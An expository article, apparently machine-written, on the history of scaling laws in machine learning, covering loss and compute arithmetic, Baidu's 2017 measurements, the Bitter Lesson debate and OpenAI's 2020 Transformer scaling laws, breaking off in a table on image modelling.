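# The scaling paradigm in machine learning: its history and its consequences for predictability and access

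## What scaling means and how it is measured

The scaling paradigm is an approach to machine learning that seeks progress mainly by using larger models, more data and more computation for training, rather than by inventing a new design for each task. It took hold between about 2012 and 2020. At the start of that period, researchers in vision, speech and translation mostly looked for better methods for their own problems. By the end, the leading laboratories were training ever larger versions of one kind of network, the Transformer. The change was based on scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's errors to the resources that went into it. The whole AI industry relies on these laws, and they are more complicated than many people assume. Beren (2026) remarks in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that people now tend to treat them as obvious and almost trivial. Following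 the debates about them requires a few terms and a little arithmetic.

### Predicting the next token

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the network on examples, scores the output, and adjusts every parameter slightly to improve the score. The size of the model is its number of parameters, N.

A language model is a network that continues text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes (Hanada, 2026), explains that a vocabulary of some tens of thousands of tokens is enough to write anything, including rare words and typing errors. The network uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The right answer is the token that actually comes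 next in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can use as much text as they can collect. The number of training tokens is called D.

Models pick up facts and skills as a by-product of learning to predict text, because predicting well takes more than grammar. One of Hanada's examples is the phrase "London is the biggest city in". A crude model that uses only the last two words, "city in", may well continue with "India", while a good continuation requires the whole phrase and some geography. Likewise, a model that can translate is better at predicting a web page that gives an English sentence and then its French translation.

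The score is the loss (also cross-entropy, or log-perplexity). For a text of n tokens it is

L = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(next token | tokens before it),

that is, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text. Lower is better. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one in ten adds 2.30. A model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same chance has a loss of about 10.8. Small differences matter more than they appear to: if the loss per token falls by ΔL, the probability of the whole text rises by a factor of e^(nΔL). For a text of 1,000 tokens, an improvement of 0.01 makes that factor about 22,000. Researchers measure loss on text they kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

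### The Transformer

Before 2017, networks for text were usually recurrent. They read one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. The summary lost information over long passages, and step 500 could not begin before step 499 had finished, so extra chips were of limited help. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped recurrence. Their network, the Transformer, computes three lists of numbers for each position in the text, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a position's query with the keys of the other positions, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. This operation, called attention, lets every position draw directly on the others, however far away. (In a language model, a mask hides the later tokens, because the model is trained to predict them.) Since no position has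 to wait for another, the network can process all positions of a training text at once, and the work consists largely of matrix multiplications, which suit graphics chips (GPUs). But attention compares every pair of positions, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs, and it beat the best earlier systems on two standard translation tests.

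### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The first stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. This produces a base model, which is awkward to use. It may follow a question with more questions, for example, because lists of questions are common in text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. Hanada describes an experiment in which 1,000 pairs were enough to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters.

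In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of imitating a text. A person, another model or an automatic check gives each answer a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more probable. The early scaling laws for language models cover only pretraining. Developers can also use computation after training, such as by letting a model reason at length or by sampling many answers and picking one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, calls this test-time scaling and notes that a better base model costs a great deal up front but improves every later answer, while test-time computation improves only the answer at hand.

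### Counting the computation

Training compute, C, is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Our World in Data (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which is a rate, not an amount. For a Transformer, N and D are enough to estimate C.

Almost all the work lies in multiplying lists of numbers by matrices of parameters. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 2N operations. The backward pass then works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed a little. For every matrix it needs two multiplications, each as large as the forward one: the first yields the corrections for that matrix's own parameters, and the second carries the error signal back to the layer before. That makes another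 4N. (The very first layer has no layer before it, and there, as Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, points out, the backward pass costs only as much as the forward one.) Over D tokens the total is

C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and it has since become the standard rule of thumb. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The training time depends on the speed of the chips, and large training runs reach only about 30–50% of their chips' peak speed, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models. A V100, a common chip around 2020, peaks at 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% of that, training this model takes one chip 37 days, or a hundred chips about nine hours. A model with ten times the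 parameters and ten times the tokens would take a hundred times as long, or about ten years on one chip.

By the same formula, doubling the model's size for a fixed C halves the number of tokens it can train on. The split between size and data that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal, and researchers have disagreed about where it lies.

The estimate leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare positions in a text. This matters little until texts are very long. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, it exceeds the rest of the computation only beyond about 64,000 tokens in a network whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide. A bigger correction applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, N must count only the parameters active for a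 given token, which can be a small part of the total.

Published compute figures are less accurate than their decimals suggest. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training their larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI counted operations layer by layer and got about 7 × 10¹⁸, less than a third as much, even though the model's design is public. Developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) now commonly disclose neither N nor D, so outsiders have to infer the compute from hardware reports or test scores. Epoch AI says its most speculative estimates, including the one for GPT-4, could be too high or too low by a factor of about 31.

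### Power laws and their price

The usual form of a scaling law, as Zhao gives it, is

L = L∞ + A · C^(−α).

L∞ is a floor, the loss that would remain however much compute one spent, since no model can foresee everything a writer will put next. A sets the height of the curve. The exponent α sets how fast the excess over the floor shrinks, and N or D can stand in the place of C. Moving the floor to the other side and taking logarithms gives

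log(L − L∞) = log A − α · log C,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On axes where each step is a factor of ten, the excess loss therefore falls along a line (measured points lie only near it), and anyone with a few cheap runs can extend it towards an expensive one.

Suppose the floor is 1.7, the exponent is 0.1, and the loss at 10²⁰ FLOP is 2.70. Three successive tenfold increases in compute lower the loss to 2.49, 2.33 and 2.20. Each removes about 21% of the remaining excess over the floor, so the absolute gains shrink. If one plots the loss without subtracting the floor, the line bends, and the apparent exponent falls from 0.034 over the first step to 0.025 over the third. Zhao therefore warns that an error in the floor distorts the exponent and any forecast based on it.

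To halve the excess loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, so the price climbs very steeply as the exponent gets smaller.

| Exponent α | Compute needed to halve the excess loss | Excess left after ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 32% |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 79% |
| 0.05 | about 1 million times | 89% |

Language models are near the bottom of the table; OpenAI's 2020 fit had an exponent for compute of about 0.05. Hanada thinks the scaling laws mattered because they hold over many orders of magnitude, so results from small models can be used to forecast the performance of a very large one. The philosopher Toby Ord focuses on the expense. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises him as arguing that the laws are rather bad news, and that progress will stall fairly soon unless the next models speed up AI research or somebody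 finds another way to scale. These views are compatible, because performance can be easy to forecast even when improving it is ruinously expensive.

The term "scaling law" overstates how general the formula is. It is fitted to a family of similar runs, and a new data mixture, network design or way of splitting text into tokens can change its constants. Losses per token are not directly comparable between models with different vocabularies. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of the field, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) discuss why published studies disagree on questions such as the best ratio of tokens to parameters. The studies use different equations, training set-ups and fitting methods, and each of these choices can affect the result. A fit is best tested on a larger run that was not used to produce it.

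### Three claims under one name

People who argue over whether scaling "works" are often arguing about different things. Late in 2024, reports spread that scaling was hitting a wall. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, granted that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had, but replied that scaling was continuing because developers could now also use compute after training (quoted in Willison, 2024). Debates about scaling involve at least three claims that need to be separated.

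The narrowest claim about scaling is that loss falls predictably with scale. This claim has the best evidence and is easy to check by training a bigger model and comparing its loss with the value predicted from smaller ones.

A stronger claim is that scaling also improves useful abilities predictably. Users care less about a model's loss than about how well it performs downstream tasks, such as writing code or answering questions. Benchmarks are the standard tests of these tasks. Epoch AI reports that compute can predict benchmark scores within one family of models. Predictions are worse across families with different data and training methods, though a correlation remains. Part of the difficulty comes from how benchmarks are scored. Zhao notes that a test can reach its ceiling while the loss is still improving, and that a pass-or-fail score can jump while the loss falls smoothly. The second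 effect is one side's explanation in the long dispute over abilities that seem to appear suddenly.

The boldest claim about scaling is the scaling hypothesis, which holds that enlarging known methods far enough will produce general intelligence. Its supporters can point to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that methods that exploit computation tend to beat methods that build in human ideas about intelligence. The online notes *Scaling Laws* count the fitted curves as evidence for Sutton's lesson, which seems fair. But the lesson compares research methods, and no point on a loss curve marks general intelligence, so one can accept both and still doubt the scaling hypothesis. Recent progress can't be credited to size alone either. *The scaling hypothesis*, an online essay, lists preference training, training on explicit reasoning and test-time compute as changes that have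 altered what a model can do for a given pretraining budget. This doesn't show that size alone would have failed.

### Predictability and access

Each stage of this history, from Baidu's experiments of 2017 to the pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, bears on two practical questions. The first is how far people can predict progress: what they forecast (a loss, a test score, or a general level of ability), how much smaller a run they based the forecast on, and whether it came true.

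The other is who can afford to take part. If better results reliably follow from more compute, those who can buy the most have an advantage that better ideas may not offset. The C in the formula measures compute, not its price. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, describes it as "logical compute", an abstraction that leaves out how efficiently real hardware and software carry out the work. Faster chips and better code can make the same C cheaper, and a better training method can reach the same loss with less of it. Access can also be partial. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and run, lets a university or a small company benefit from a training run it could never have paid for, but gives it no say in how the developer carried out that run.

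## Baidu's 2017 experiments and the early case for scale

Until the 2010s, researchers who worked on images, speech and text used largely separate methods. Vision programs searched for edges or simple solid shapes, and later used hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) recounts that many entrants in a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract into their systems. A typical language-processing paper presented a new system that beat its rivals, often only slightly, on a standard task. Training sets hardly grew, and their average size in papers at an annual workshop on "very large corpora" was about the same in 2000 as in 1995.

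### Two early signs

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Microsoft researchers Banko and Brill complained that researchers still tuned and compared their methods on a million words or less, although hundreds of billions of words were available online. They chose the task of picking the correct word from a set that people confuse, such as "to", "two" and "too", for which any well-edited text provides the right answers. According to their companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they trained five learning methods on up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task, and tested them on a million words of the Wall Street Journal.

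Accuracy kept rising up to a billion words, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in data. The worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with one million. A trivial program that only counted neighbouring words was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, so the small comparisons common in journals may have favoured the wrong methods. Banko and Brill examined the errors that one method still made after a billion words, and judged that more text might fix 57% of them but would not fix another 42%, because the few nearby words the program looked at did not contain the answer.

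The other sign came from vision, where AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the 2012 round of the annual contest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by a wide margin. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, traces such networks to 1982 and their training by backpropagation (the backward pass described earlier) to 1989. Graphics chips later made deep networks practical to train. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

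AlexNet made neural networks respectable, but the field didn't turn to scaling right away. Researchers spent the next several years inventing new designs. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and dates the age of scaling from 2020.

### What Baidu measured

Nine researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, made the first broad measurement of scaling. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) observed that finding better designs depends on "unreliable epiphany", and asked whether more data and computation offered a safer way to make progress. Theorists had long predicted that error should fall as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent α of 0.5 or 1, but nobody had checked whether real systems in many fields behaved this way.

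The procedure was the same in each field. The team took a leading network and a large dataset, shuffled the data, and divided it into nested subsets that roughly doubled in size at each step (0.1% of the whole, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on), over two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every network on the same validation set. On the smallest subset, they trained many versions of the network with different numbers and widths of layers, and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. They used its size to guess what sizes would suit the next subset, then repeated the search there. The fitted curve therefore joins the best network found at each data size, so it isn't limited by the capacity of any single network. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time in total.

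The team covered four domains and split language modelling into words and characters. Most of the networks were recurrent, including the LSTM (long short-term memory), which was then the standard network for text. For images they used ResNets, which are deep convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers. The last column of the table applies the earlier halving rule, 2^(1/α), to data.

| Domain | Networks | Measure of error | Exponent α | Data needed to halve the error |
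|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, German to English | LSTM with attention | wrong tokens | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Language modelling, words | LSTM; recurrent highway network | loss | 0.066–0.070 | 20,000–36,000 times |
| Language modelling, characters | recurrent highway network | loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Image classification | ResNet | wrong first guess | 0.309 | about 9 times |
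| Speech recognition | Deep Speech 2; attention model | wrong characters | 0.296–0.299 | about 10 times |

Every domain followed a power law, and the exponent for the main measure of error was always well below what theory had predicted. The exponents are not all equally reliable. The one for translation is a projection, and the one for images depends on how errors are counted. For the same set of ResNets, the exponent rises from 0.31 to 0.49 if a network gets credit when the right label is among its top five guesses.

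The power law also had limits at both ends. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the ResNets did no better than chance. With enough data, error should stop falling because some examples are mislabelled or ambiguous, but none of the real tasks reached that point. The best network size grew more slowly than the dataset, and word models needed about five times the parameters for ten times the text.

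The most surprising result was that a better design lowered the line relating error to data on logarithmic axes but barely changed its slope. Two-layer LSTMs beat four-layer ones by about 1.5%, but both improved at the same rate as data grew, as did highway networks, which have a quite different internal structure. Although the two speech systems both used recurrent layers, they differed considerably in how they turned sound into letters, and their exponents, which set the slopes, were only 0.003 apart. In the character models, a different optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) lowered the curve by about 5% and left its slope nearly unchanged. At that slope, lowering the loss by 5% has about the same effect as training on 1.7 times as much data.

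If the lines are parallel, a laboratory can save compute by comparing designs on small datasets and expect the best one to stay ahead on large ones. Hestness and colleagues recommended this, provided the small dataset is large enough for models to do better than guessing. In Banko and Brill's results, however, the lines crossed, so the best design on a small dataset may not be the best on a large one.

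Baidu's largest models often performed worse than the trend. The researchers attributed this to poor tuning, adjusted the batch sizes and learning rates, and closed much of the gap. They were probably right about the tuning, but retuning the runs that miss a law makes the law hard to refute. They also did not publish a forecast for a far larger run and then train it, which would have been a sharper test.

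The Baidu researchers said only that they had "yet to find" anything that changed the exponent, and others have since found ways to change it. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a redesigned recommendation model whose exponent for training compute is about three times that of its predecessor. In language, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes a network that gains parameters during training and has a better exponent than the standard design. A law fitted to runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP correctly predicted the loss of a run eight times larger than the largest of them. Both results concern compute, whereas Baidu's exponents concern data, so they don't directly contradict the 2017 measurements, but they do show that the task alone does not determine the exponent. A better exponent also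 helps far more than a lower curve with the same exponent, because its advantage grows with scale.

### Why the paper changed little at first

A 2018 blog review with the same title as the Baidu paper, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, called the paper wonderful and suggested it could affect company strategies. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) extended the approach to predict error from model size and data size together. But the leading laboratories did not reorganise their work around scaling curves until OpenAI published its own scaling laws in 2020.

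Why the paper had little immediate influence can only be inferred, mostly from the paper itself. Its results for language were discouraging, since halving the loss of a word model would take tens of thousands of times as much text. Image and speech models improved much faster with more data, but people had to label or transcribe that data. The paper also did not test the Transformer, which had appeared six months earlier and would soon make the paper's networks out of date. Few groups could have repeated the work anyway, because the longest runs took six weeks and the largest models often ran out of memory on the GPUs of the time. Finally, the paper presented only graphs and no new system. I suspect this mattered a good deal, though nothing in the record proves it.

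### How fast training compute grew

While the Baidu paper still had few readers, OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. At the pace of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it would have grown 7-fold.

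Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, revised OpenAI's estimate of compute growth using 123 systems dating back to 1952, compared with OpenAI's 15. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary systems. A separate group of very large systems appeared in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, and compute in that group doubled every 9.9 months. On this account, OpenAI had fitted a single trend to both groups, and the jump from ordinary to very large systems made growth look faster than it was in either group.

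Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months multiplies compute by about 200,000, while one of 9.9 months multiplies it by about 67, so the difference matters a great deal for forecasts. The faster trend no longer held by 2020. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of that year, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

The revised figures are also uncertain. The large-scale trend rests on 16 systems, and its doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 17 months. The researchers chose these systems by intuition, then found a statistical rule to justify the choice, and they say they are not confident in the distinction between them and the rest. The paper gives the gap between the two groups as 10–100 times in one place and 100–1,000 times in another. The large systems fairly clearly came from big corporations, whose budgets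 presumably let them break away from the older trend.

### The bitter lesson

In March 2019, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, based an argument on this kind of history. Sutton's essay starts from the falling price of computation. Over the few years a research project lasts, the available computation is nearly constant, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the problem. This works at first and is satisfying, but progress eventually plateaus. The additions can even get in the way, because they make a method more complicated and less able to use extra computation. Meanwhile computation becomes vastly cheaper, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, a general method that improves with more computation. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning.

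Sutton supports this with four cases. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, though its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract, and were later beaten by deep learning, which uses even less human knowledge and more computation. In vision, networks that assume little beyond convolution and a few invariances replaced hand-designed features.

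The cases are real, but Sutton picked them and doesn't look for counterexamples. Falling prices also explain less than his premise suggests. If chips improving at the pace of Moore's law account for a factor of 7 between 2012 and 2018, most of the 300,000-fold growth must have come from using more chips, better-suited chips and longer runs. A researcher who waited for cheaper computation would have fallen far behind a company that bought it early. Sutton's argument about which methods win doesn't address who will be able to use them.

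### Brooks on human design and cost

Within about a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson*, in which he argued that human design had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolutional networks to treat an object as the same wherever it appears in the picture. A network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network, the training procedure and the labels. Where designers leave something out, the system can fail badly. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver would make that mistake, since stop signs are red.

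Sutton had already granted that vision networks contain convolution and certain invariances, so the two disagree partly over how much built-in structure a "general" method may have. Efficiency figures support Brooks's view that ingenuity still counts. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. Moore's law would give a factor of about 11 over the same seven years. In translation, according to OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the Transformer needed 61 times less training compute to outperform a system from three years earlier. But these gains also fit Sutton's lesson quite well, because the Transformer contains no grammar or dictionary, and its designers applied their ingenuity to making better use of computation.

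Brooks also complained that many of the networks of 2019 needed so much computation that only very large companies could pay for it, which put them out of reach of individuals and even large university departments. Brooks noted that Moore's law was slowing, and that a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for the human brain. The point about who could pay was correct and is even more true now. But Brooks's forecast that this was not a sustainable way to make further progress has held up poorly, because the largest companies kept raising their budgets and their systems kept improving.

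### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, raised another problem with histories written by people whose methods succeeded. She used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled instructions largely one after another and moved data through a narrow channel to memory, which made large matrix multiplications very slow. Symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, suited the machines and programming languages of the day. Researchers later found that chips built for video games were good at multiplying matrices.

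If so, "methods that use computation" is too vague a description of what wins, because a method also has to suit the available chips. Hooker suggests that capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to cope better with rotated objects and with how parts make up a whole, may be losing out today for this reason. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on the chips that favour standard networks. Designing a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million, so an unproven idea was unlikely to get one of its own. Hooker admits that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware, so the argument gives a reason to doubt that the best methods won but doesn't identify a better one.

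Hooker also doubted that ever larger networks would be worthwhile. The number of parameters nearly doubled between two versions of Google's Inception network, from 21.8 to 41.1 million, but accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 78.8% to 80%. That small gain is also consistent with a power law with a small exponent, and developers who could afford larger networks kept building them.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about the Transformer, suggesting that chips optimised for it could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which might prove better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) had replied to Hooker that researchers also influence hardware, since they can help create a market for hardware that is not yet widely available by writing algorithms for it. Predictable scaling probably makes this harder. Hestness and colleagues had pointed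 out that chip designers could use the measured curves to estimate how much accuracy a faster chip would bring. Designers can make such estimates only for networks that people have already measured, which makes those networks the safer investment.

### Sutton on language models

Many people have cited the bitter lesson as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton is not sure that these models fit it. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models are clearly a way to use massive computation, but also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from what people have written. They may therefore run into the limits of that text and lose to systems that learn from experience, by acting and seeing what happens. That would be another example of the bitter lesson.

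Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience, and pointed to models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. Sutton said that researchers could always begin with human knowledge and add a scalable method later, but that in practice they get locked into the first approach. This reply relies on the historical pattern, but elsewhere in the interview Sutton gives that pattern little weight, calling the lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70 years. Sutton also admitted being surprised by how well neural networks handle language, and said that general methods such as search and learning had "just totally won" against systems built on human knowledge.

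## OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws for language models

Baidu's researchers had measured scaling mostly on recurrent networks, and their results were least encouraging for language. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues at OpenAI published a similar study of the Transformer. They covered a much wider range of model sizes and concluded, as Baidu's team had not, that anyone with more compute should use most of it to train a bigger model. OpenAI built GPT-3 the same year, partly because of these results.

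### The experiment

The text came from WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each link had earned at least three points from other users, which served as a simple sign that somebody found the page worth reading. The collection contained about 23 billion tokens, of which the researchers held back 660 million for testing.

The researchers trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on portions of the text ranging from 22 million tokens to the whole collection. In other runs they varied the network's depth and width, the passage length, and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters). A standard run adjusted the parameters 250,000 times, using about half a million tokens each time, so it went through the full collection nearly six times.

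"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" leaves embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of its parameter counts. This makes a big difference in small models. A network with two layers, each 128 numbers wide, has about 390,000 parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in the table. In a network with 48 layers of width 1,600, the table is only about 5% of the total. Depth seemed to matter a great deal when the researchers counted the table, but models of different depths fell on a single line when they left it out. Excluding the table later turned out to be one reason the paper's advice on model size was wrong.

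### Three laws and a joint law

Each of the three laws applies when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful.

| Scarce resource | Fitted law | Fall in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% | about a million times |

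C is measured in petaflop-days, each equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The compute law gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop-day, 2.37 for ten and 2.11 for a hundred. The large constants have no fundamental meaning because they depend on how text is split into tokens. The trends held over six orders of magnitude in parameters, eight in compute and a little over two in data, and the researchers saw no sign of results departing from them at the upper end. Two runs that differed only in their random starting values typically ended with losses about 0.02 apart.

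The compute law is based partly on estimated compute. Larger batches speed up training with little extra compute up to a certain size, beyond which they waste compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models at one fixed batch size, then calculated how much compute each would have needed with small enough batches. Without this correction, the exponent was 0.057, and halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute instead of a million.

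In practice, model size and data often run short together, so the researchers also fitted a joint law:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D.

The formula reduces to the law for parameters when data is unlimited, because the last term vanishes, and to the law for data when the model is unlimited, because the first term vanishes. Fitting this formula shifted the constants slightly, to α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. For a billion parameters and 22 billion tokens, it gives a loss of 2.37. Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss to 2.12 on the same text, or to 1.95 with unlimited text. Increasing both parameters and text tenfold gives 1.97.

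The penalty for having too little text depends on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid it. The formula fitted well except on the smallest dataset, which a model read in full in 40 parameter updates. The researchers chose the formula partly because they could expand it in integer powers of 1/D, though they acknowledged that the theoretical support for this was weak.

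The researchers also tested the models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training collection, WebText2. The loss on these texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, and it fell as the loss on WebText2 fell. This made the forecasts more useful, because a developer could expect an improvement on one kind of text to carry over to others.

### Network shape and the comparison with LSTMs

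A Transformer of a given size can be deep and narrow or shallow and wide, because its parameter count, N, is about 12 times the number of layers times the square of the width. Kaplan and colleagues held N fixed and varied the shape. A network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Only networks with a single layer or extreme ratios of depth to width deviated clearly from the trend.

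A 3% difference in loss is very small compared with a million-fold range of sizes. But it would still matter to a company about to start an expensive training run, because at an exponent of 0.050, lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute.

The OpenAI researchers suggested that shape would matter little if a deep Transformer behaved like a collection of shallower ones. Liu and Gore (2026) develop this idea in *Neural Scaling Universality*. They treat the loss as including one error proportional to 1/width and another proportional to 1/depth. For a fixed number of parameters, a wider network must be shallower, so reducing one error increases the other, and their sum changes very little near its minimum. They fitted this to published losses from DeepMind's Chinchilla models and found that the best ratio of width to depth was about 64. Ratios between 20 and 180 raised the reducible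 part of the loss by less than 5%.

This tolerance applies only within the Transformer family. The OpenAI team also trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that Baidu had used, on the same text and with passages of the same length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later tokens, as one would expect from networks that rely on a running summary of earlier text.

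Recurrent Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, did slightly better than ordinary Transformers for the same number of parameters but slightly worse for the same compute.

### Where to spend more compute

Larger models learned faster. They needed fewer adjustments, and less text, to reach any given loss. The researchers fitted this with another formula, in which S is the number of adjustments, corrected for batch size:

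L(N, S) = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (S_c/S)^0.76.

For a fixed compute budget, a larger N shrinks the first term but leaves fewer adjustments to shrink the second. The best balance was for N to grow as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27, so ten times the compute called for a model 5.4 times larger but only 1.9 times as much text. Training should also stop early, when the loss is still about 10% above the level where it would settle. The common practice was to train until the loss was within about 2% of that level. Stopping early with a model 2.7 times larger would reach the same loss with 65% less compute. The exact size was not critical, as a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needed at most 20% more compute.

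OpenAI's researchers wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." Baidu's team had earlier found that the best model size grew more slowly than the dataset, which is nearly the opposite, although the team was not dividing a fixed compute budget between the two. In 2022 DeepMind showed that OpenAI's method put too much of the compute budget into model size and too little into data.

While it was in use, the recipe favoured organisations with many chips. The number of training steps grew only as C^0.03, where C is training compute, so nearly all the extra text could go into larger batches, which many chips can process in parallel. A company could therefore buy more computing power and get a better model without waiting much longer for it. Universities with only a few GPUs could collect the same web pages, but they could not fit a very large model in memory.

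The researchers also pointed out a contradiction between two of their scaling laws. If the amount of text grows with compute C only as C^0.27, the data law allows the loss to fall no faster than about C^−0.03. The compute law predicts a faster fall, as C^−0.050, so its predicted loss must eventually drop below the lowest loss the data law allows. The researchers estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop-days (roughly 10²⁴ FLOP), with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, but warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten either way. They conjectured that a Transformer might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Developers have since used far more compute than that, and their models have kept improving, so the contradiction now looks more like a sign that the paper's training recipe used too little text.

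### Images, video and mathematics

Nine months later, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), by an overlapping OpenAI team, tested whether the pattern held beyond language. The team trained Transformers to predict web images (about 100 million of them) one colour value at a time, 100 hours of video in compressed form, pairs of images and captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. Unlike the earlier fits, these included a floor on the loss, L∞. The table gives the results for compute, with the earlier language results for comparison.

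| Data | Floor | Exponent α | Compute needed to halve the excess loss | Best model size grows as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | about 40 times | C^0.64 |
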